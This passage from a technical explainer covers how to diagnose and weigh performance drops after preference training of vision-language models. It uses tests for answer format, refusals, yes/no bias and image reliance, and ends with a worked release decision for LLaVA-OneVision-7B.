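The blend can also vary with the task. At $\lambda=2$, the second-turn score was 5.6 in the main experiment, probably because the preference data contained only single-turn conversations. When Zhu and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.7 or less for the second turn and kept higher values for the first, scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.7. A vision-language system could similarly use the trained model for descriptions and a blend closer to the original model for documents, provided it can distinguish the two kinds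 of request.

To avoid running two models, a developer can train one model to reproduce the blended probabilities. Zhu and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in 200 training steps. With $\lambda=1.5$, the new model scored 85.2% on a mathematics test, matching the fully trained model, and used slightly fewer tokens.

All these blending experiments used text models. The developer of a vision-language model needs the same kind of table, but with a hallucination score instead of the win rate, a column for coverage, and a column for each general ability that matters.

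### How model makers order the stages

Developers usually put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) notes that performance drops substantially when the order is reversed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights in every layer more than reinforcement learning did, and the paper suggests that this fine-tuning overwrites what the model has just learned. A developer who uses supervised fine-tuning to recover a preference-trained model's lost ability therefore risks bringing the hallucinations back.

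Alibaba's 2025 technical report for Qwen2.5-VL describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Both stages kept the image encoder frozen, and DPO used each preference sample only once. Later that year, Alibaba switched to reinforcement learning as the last stage for Qwen3-VL, with one part for tasks with checkable answers and another for instruction following and general preferences.

InternVL3 followed supervised fine-tuning with mixed preference optimisation, and InternVL3.5 added online reinforcement learning after that. Mixed preference optimisation first improves the model on fixed preference pairs, which takes little compute, and the online stage then refines it on its own answers.

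These reports contain little about lost ability. Alibaba published scores for the finished Qwen2.5-VL models, which don't show what the DPO stage changed. The InternVL3 report compares models with and without preference training, and its two largest models gained about four points. But the comparison used seven tests of reasoning, the skill the preference data targeted.

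## Diagnosing a drop and deciding whether to accept the model

A lower score after preference training may mean the model has become worse at interpreting images. It may also mean the model answers correctly in a form the scoring program cannot read, or recognises an object but no longer mentions it. These problems need different remedies, so a developer should find the cause before rejecting or retraining the model.

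A good place to start is with the questions that the starting model got right and the trained model got wrong. Reading a hundred of these answers side by side will often suggest a cause, which one of these tests can then check:

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer format | Re-score with a lenient parser, then repeat with a stricter prompt | The gap between the models shrinks |
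| Shorter or more cautious answers | Compare length, coverage and refusal rate, then ask directly about what the model left out | The model knows the answer when asked |
| Shifted yes/no balance | Compare the share of "yes" answers on balanced questions | The gap shrinks when both models say "yes" equally often |
| Weaker use of the image | Repeat with the image removed or swapped | The trained model's answers change less than the starting model's |
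| Lost skill | All of the above | The gap remains |

Several causes can act at once. Every test should include both the starting model and the trained model, because a more lenient scoring rule usually raises the starting model's score too.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

On GQA, a model that replies "The car is red" gets no credit when the expected answer is "red". Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, call this superficial forgetting. In essential forgetting, the model gives a wrong answer in the right form. To separate the two, they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 that had not yet had its instruction training on eight image tasks in turn. They scored its answers by exact match and also had a language model, Qwen1.5-32B, judge their content.

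| Weights trained | ScienceQA, exact match | ScienceQA, judge | Average loss, exact match | Average loss, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 73.5% | 30.4 points | 8.7 points |
| Low-rank adapters | 54.1% | 74.1% | 28.6 points | 16.7 points |

ScienceQA came first in the sequence and requires the letter of an option, while several later tasks taught the model to answer in words. The two training methods look about equally harmful under exact match, but low-rank adapters caused almost twice as much loss as the other method under the judge's scores. The scoring rule can therefore change which method looks safer.

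However, the judge was too lenient. It often gave a high score to a bare "Yes", even when that did not answer the question. On a task that requires the coordinates of a described object, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0% under the standard rule and 78% under the judge.

A safer approach is to use a language model only to extract the answer from the response. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a GPT model reads the response and the options and identifies the chosen option, without solving the question again or correcting the reasoning. A program then compares the choice with the answer key. A small model can do this kind of scoring. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) used one with 4 billion parameters, whose verdicts agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5's.

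The results table should also list the share of answers that the parser cannot read. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule-based parser found no answer in 47% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3's responses on MMLU-Pro, compared with 6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. If preference training changes this share, the benchmark score will change even if the model's knowledge does not.

A stricter prompt, such as "Answer with one word", shows whether the model can still produce the required answer format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned text models to reason in Greek and found that commonsense scores fell by about 3 points in all twelve versions they compared. When they asked the same questions in a constrained answer format, scores rose by 1.7 points instead. A drop that appears in every run is unlikely to be chance, but the answer format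 can still cause it.

Another comparison used only the responses that contained the requested final line. For a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters, the drop in mathematics shrank from 9.6 points to 0.2, but the drop in commonsense shrank only from 6.6 to 4.0. Asking the questions again is a better test, because the excluded responses may come from the harder questions.

Word probabilities can also show whether training has changed how a model tends to respond. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects and then had it caption ordinary pictures. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more likely number words became in the captions, the more the model's scores fell on eight unrelated tests (a rank correlation of 0.84). For a preference-trained model, a similar probe could track the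 probability that an answer to a multiple-choice question begins with an option letter.

All three experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which tends to change a model more than DPO does. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured 52 aspects of behaviour in text models and found an average decline of less than 3% after DPO, compared with about 13% after supervised fine-tuning. But format probably matters after DPO too. In Qiu and colleagues' tests of plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the GQA score was higher at $\beta=0.2$ than at 0.1 but the SEED-Bench score was lower, which a general loss of visual ability would hardly explain.

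A format change is still a problem if another program has to read the answers, but more varied training data can reduce it. When Chen and colleagues converted a fifth of each training set into other answer styles, the average exact-match loss with low-rank adapters fell from 28.6 points to 20.3.

### Saying less or declining to answer

Accuracy tests can miss a change in how much a model says. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data. Its scores for knowledge and instruction following stayed within 1% of their starting values, but its verbosity score fell by 4.3%. Later training can reverse such changes. In Llama models, supervised fine-tuning lowered coverage of the expected content by 14.1%, and DPO then raised it to 4.8% above the starting level.

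Most benchmarks count refusals as wrong, so refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. Suppose the starting model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 640 right, while the trained model declines 140 and gets 600 right. Its accuracy has fallen from 64% to 60%, but it is right on 70% of the questions it does answer. That doesn't prove it has kept its ability, because it may have declined the hardest questions. The developer should ask the 140 again and require a best guess. If 40 of those guesses are right, the total is back to 640, and the model is more cautious but no less able.

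Scoring also needs a rule for hedged answers. For questions with a few fixed answers, *TRAPSBench* (2026) counts a hedged response as correct if it clearly indicates the right one. Scoring the same responses with and without this rule shows how much of a drop comes from hedging.

For descriptions, the developer can list the real objects that the starting model mentioned and the trained model left out, then ask the trained model whether each one is in the picture. The list should include an equal number of absent objects, so that a tendency to answer "yes" is not mistaken for recognition. If the model recognises the omitted objects when asked, a prompt for more detail may restore them to its descriptions, though it may also bring back hallucinations.

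### A shift between "yes" and "no"

*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) shows how much a change in how readily a model answers "yes" can affect its score. One experiment left the model's vision unchanged but made "yes" less likely by the same amount on all 3,000 of POPE's hardest questions. Precision rose from 86.6% to 92.2%, recall fell from 78.3% to 72.5%, and F1 fell from 82.2 to 81.1. These figures imply that the share of "yes" answers fell from about 45% to 39%.

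A change in the prompt can also raise a score. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on POPE for models that said "no" too often. The gain was larger than that from SID, a method designed to reduce hallucination.

To remove the effect of answering habits, the developer can record a score for each question,

$$s=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}),$$

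and calculate how often a question about a present object has a higher $s$ than a question about an absent one. Adding the same amount to every $s$ changes the share of "yes" answers but leaves this figure unchanged. If it is the same for both models, the trained model can still tell present objects from absent ones as well as before. A simpler option is to shift the threshold for "yes" until both models say it equally often, then score them again.

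The balance of "yes" and "no" answers needs checking separately for each type of question. *H-POPE* (2024) found that models leaned toward "yes" when asked whether an object was present but mostly toward "no" when asked about its attributes, so an overall "yes" share near 50% can hide both biases. A fall in "yes" answers may also be intended. Wadhawan and colleagues report it as a benefit of training on VaPR.

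### Weaker use of the image

A model can lose accuracy because it relies more on the question and less on the picture. Preference training could cause this, since Bunny learned much the same from its preference pairs with or without the images. To test for this, the developer repeats each question with a picture from another question and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the trained model keeps its answer more often than the starting model, it is probably using the image less. If its answers change as often as the starting model's but are more often wrong on the original pictures, it still responds to the image but interprets it less accurately.

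On yes/no questions, a shift in the balance between "yes" and "no" answers can look like this effect. A model that ignores the image and says "no" at random 70% of the time will repeat its answer in $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of cases, compared with 50% for a model that says "yes" and "no" equally often. Open questions mostly avoid this problem. For these, the developer can compare the log-probability of the correct answer given the right image with its log-probability given the wrong one. A smaller average difference after training means the image has less influence on the answer.

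Removing the image shows how much of its score the model can get from the text alone. But a missing image is an unusual input, and the model may reasonably decline to answer, so swapping in a different image usually gives a clearer result.

### Lost skill

If the gap remains in all these tests, the model has probably lost some skill. A loss of counting ability, for example, should appear whether the model writes a number, picks an option or judges a proposed count. Another check is to train the model briefly on an unrelated task. When Zhu and colleagues taught LLaVA-OneVision counting and then another skill, some of its lower scores on other tasks recovered, although the new training data contained none of those tasks. A score that recovers this way was probably low because the model's answering habits had changed.

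The drop may also come from a single training run rather than the method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, and measured scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of responses lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so format may again have been partly responsible. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to test only that model, but rejecting the training method requires several runs.

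### A worked decision for LLaVA-OneVision-7B

Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with plain DPO and with DA-DPO, their variant, which adjusts $\beta$ for each pair's difficulty. A developer could release either model or keep the original.

| Measure | Starting model | Plain DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 70.4% | 59.0% | 51.8% |
| AMBER, mentioned objects that are hallucinated | 8.4% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
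| AMBER coverage | 74.8% | 66.5% | 64.1% |
| AMBER yes/no questions, F1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| POPE, F1 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| GQA | 59.6 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| SEED-Bench | 75.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 80.0 | 72.9 | 73.7 |

With DA-DPO, short-answer accuracy is almost back to its starting level. GQA is 0.4 points lower and SEED-Bench 0.2, both well within the margin of error. Descriptions have not recovered, and they mention even fewer real objects than after plain DPO. LLaVA-Bench is still more than six points down, but its 60 questions are too few to establish a difference of that size.

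The small drop on POPE may come from the models answering "no" more often. That would explain why both trained models score lower on POPE but higher on AMBER's yes/no questions. The drop of about one point also matches the one that *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* reports from uniformly suppressing "yes".

The AMBER scores also give a rough idea of what the lower hallucination rate cost. If coverage is $c$ and the hallucinated share of mentioned objects is $h$, the model invents about $c\,h/(1-h)$ objects for each real object in the pictures. This is approximate because AMBER averages its scores over images. For every 100 real objects, the results are:

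| Model | Real objects mentioned | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.8 | 6.9 |
| Plain DPO | 66.5 | 5.5 |
| DA-DPO | 64.1 | 4.8 |

DA-DPO therefore removes about two invented objects, but also almost eleven real ones. If the starting model had kept its own error rate but mentioned fewer objects, matching DA-DPO's coverage, it would have invented 5.9. About half of the improvement could thus come from mentioning fewer objects.

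#### Describing images for blind users

A blind user cannot check a description against the picture. An invented object can mislead the user, and an omitted one may remain unknown. Suppose the developer decides in advance to choose the model with the fewest hallucinated descriptions among those that reach a minimum coverage. The choice then depends entirely on that minimum:

| Minimum coverage | Models that qualify | Choice |
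|---|---|---|
| 70% | Starting model | Starting model |
| 65% | Starting model and plain DPO | Plain DPO |
| 60% | All three | DA-DPO |

These minimums are examples, and a real one should come from work with blind users. With a 65% minimum for coverage, plain DPO is the model to choose, even though DA-DPO hallucinates less and does better on GQA and SEED-Bench. That result could easily change, because DPO is only 1.5 points above the minimum and DA-DPO only 0.9 points below it, and the margin of error for coverage can't be calculated from the published averages. If the developer requires at least 70% coverage and hallucinations in no more than 60% of descriptions, no model qualifies. The next step would then be to blend the trained model with the original or to train again, since lowering the minimum after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

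#### Answering questions about documents

For documents, a short correct answer matters more than a full description, so coverage of objects in photographs has little bearing on the choice. Suppose the developer will accept a fall of at most two points in short-answer accuracy and requires the whole 95% interval to lie within that limit. If the tests had their usual number of questions, the intervals are roughly:

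| Model | Fall on GQA | Fall on SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 3.4 to 5.8 points | 1.1 to 3.1 points |
| DA-DPO | −0.8 to 1.6 points | −0.8 to 1.2 points |

Plain DPO fails and DA-DPO passes. With a one-point limit, DA-DPO would also fail unless a paired comparison of the saved answers narrowed its confidence intervals.

Passing makes DA-DPO only a candidate for adoption. None of the reported tests focuses on documents, and the results don't show that DA-DPO makes fewer errors when reading them, which would be the reason to adopt it for this use. The developer should keep the starting model until it has compared both models on the same questions about invoices, forms, charts or other documents its users will bring.

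#### What the scores leave unknown

Qiu and colleagues do not report answer lengths, refusal rates or the share of "yes" answers for these models, so the causes suggested here are unconfirmed. The GQA drop after plain DPO could come from a change in answer format, a loss of skill or both, and the only way to tell is to check the individual answers. Qiu and colleagues also report no text-only tests, and no repeated runs to show how much the benchmark scores vary with the random seed.

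Coverage also gives every object equal weight. Leaving out a cloud lowers it as much as leaving out a step in front of a door, so two models with the same coverage could differ greatly in how useful they are to a blind user. To check for this, the developer would have to list the objects missing from the trained models' descriptions and ask users which ones they needed to know about.
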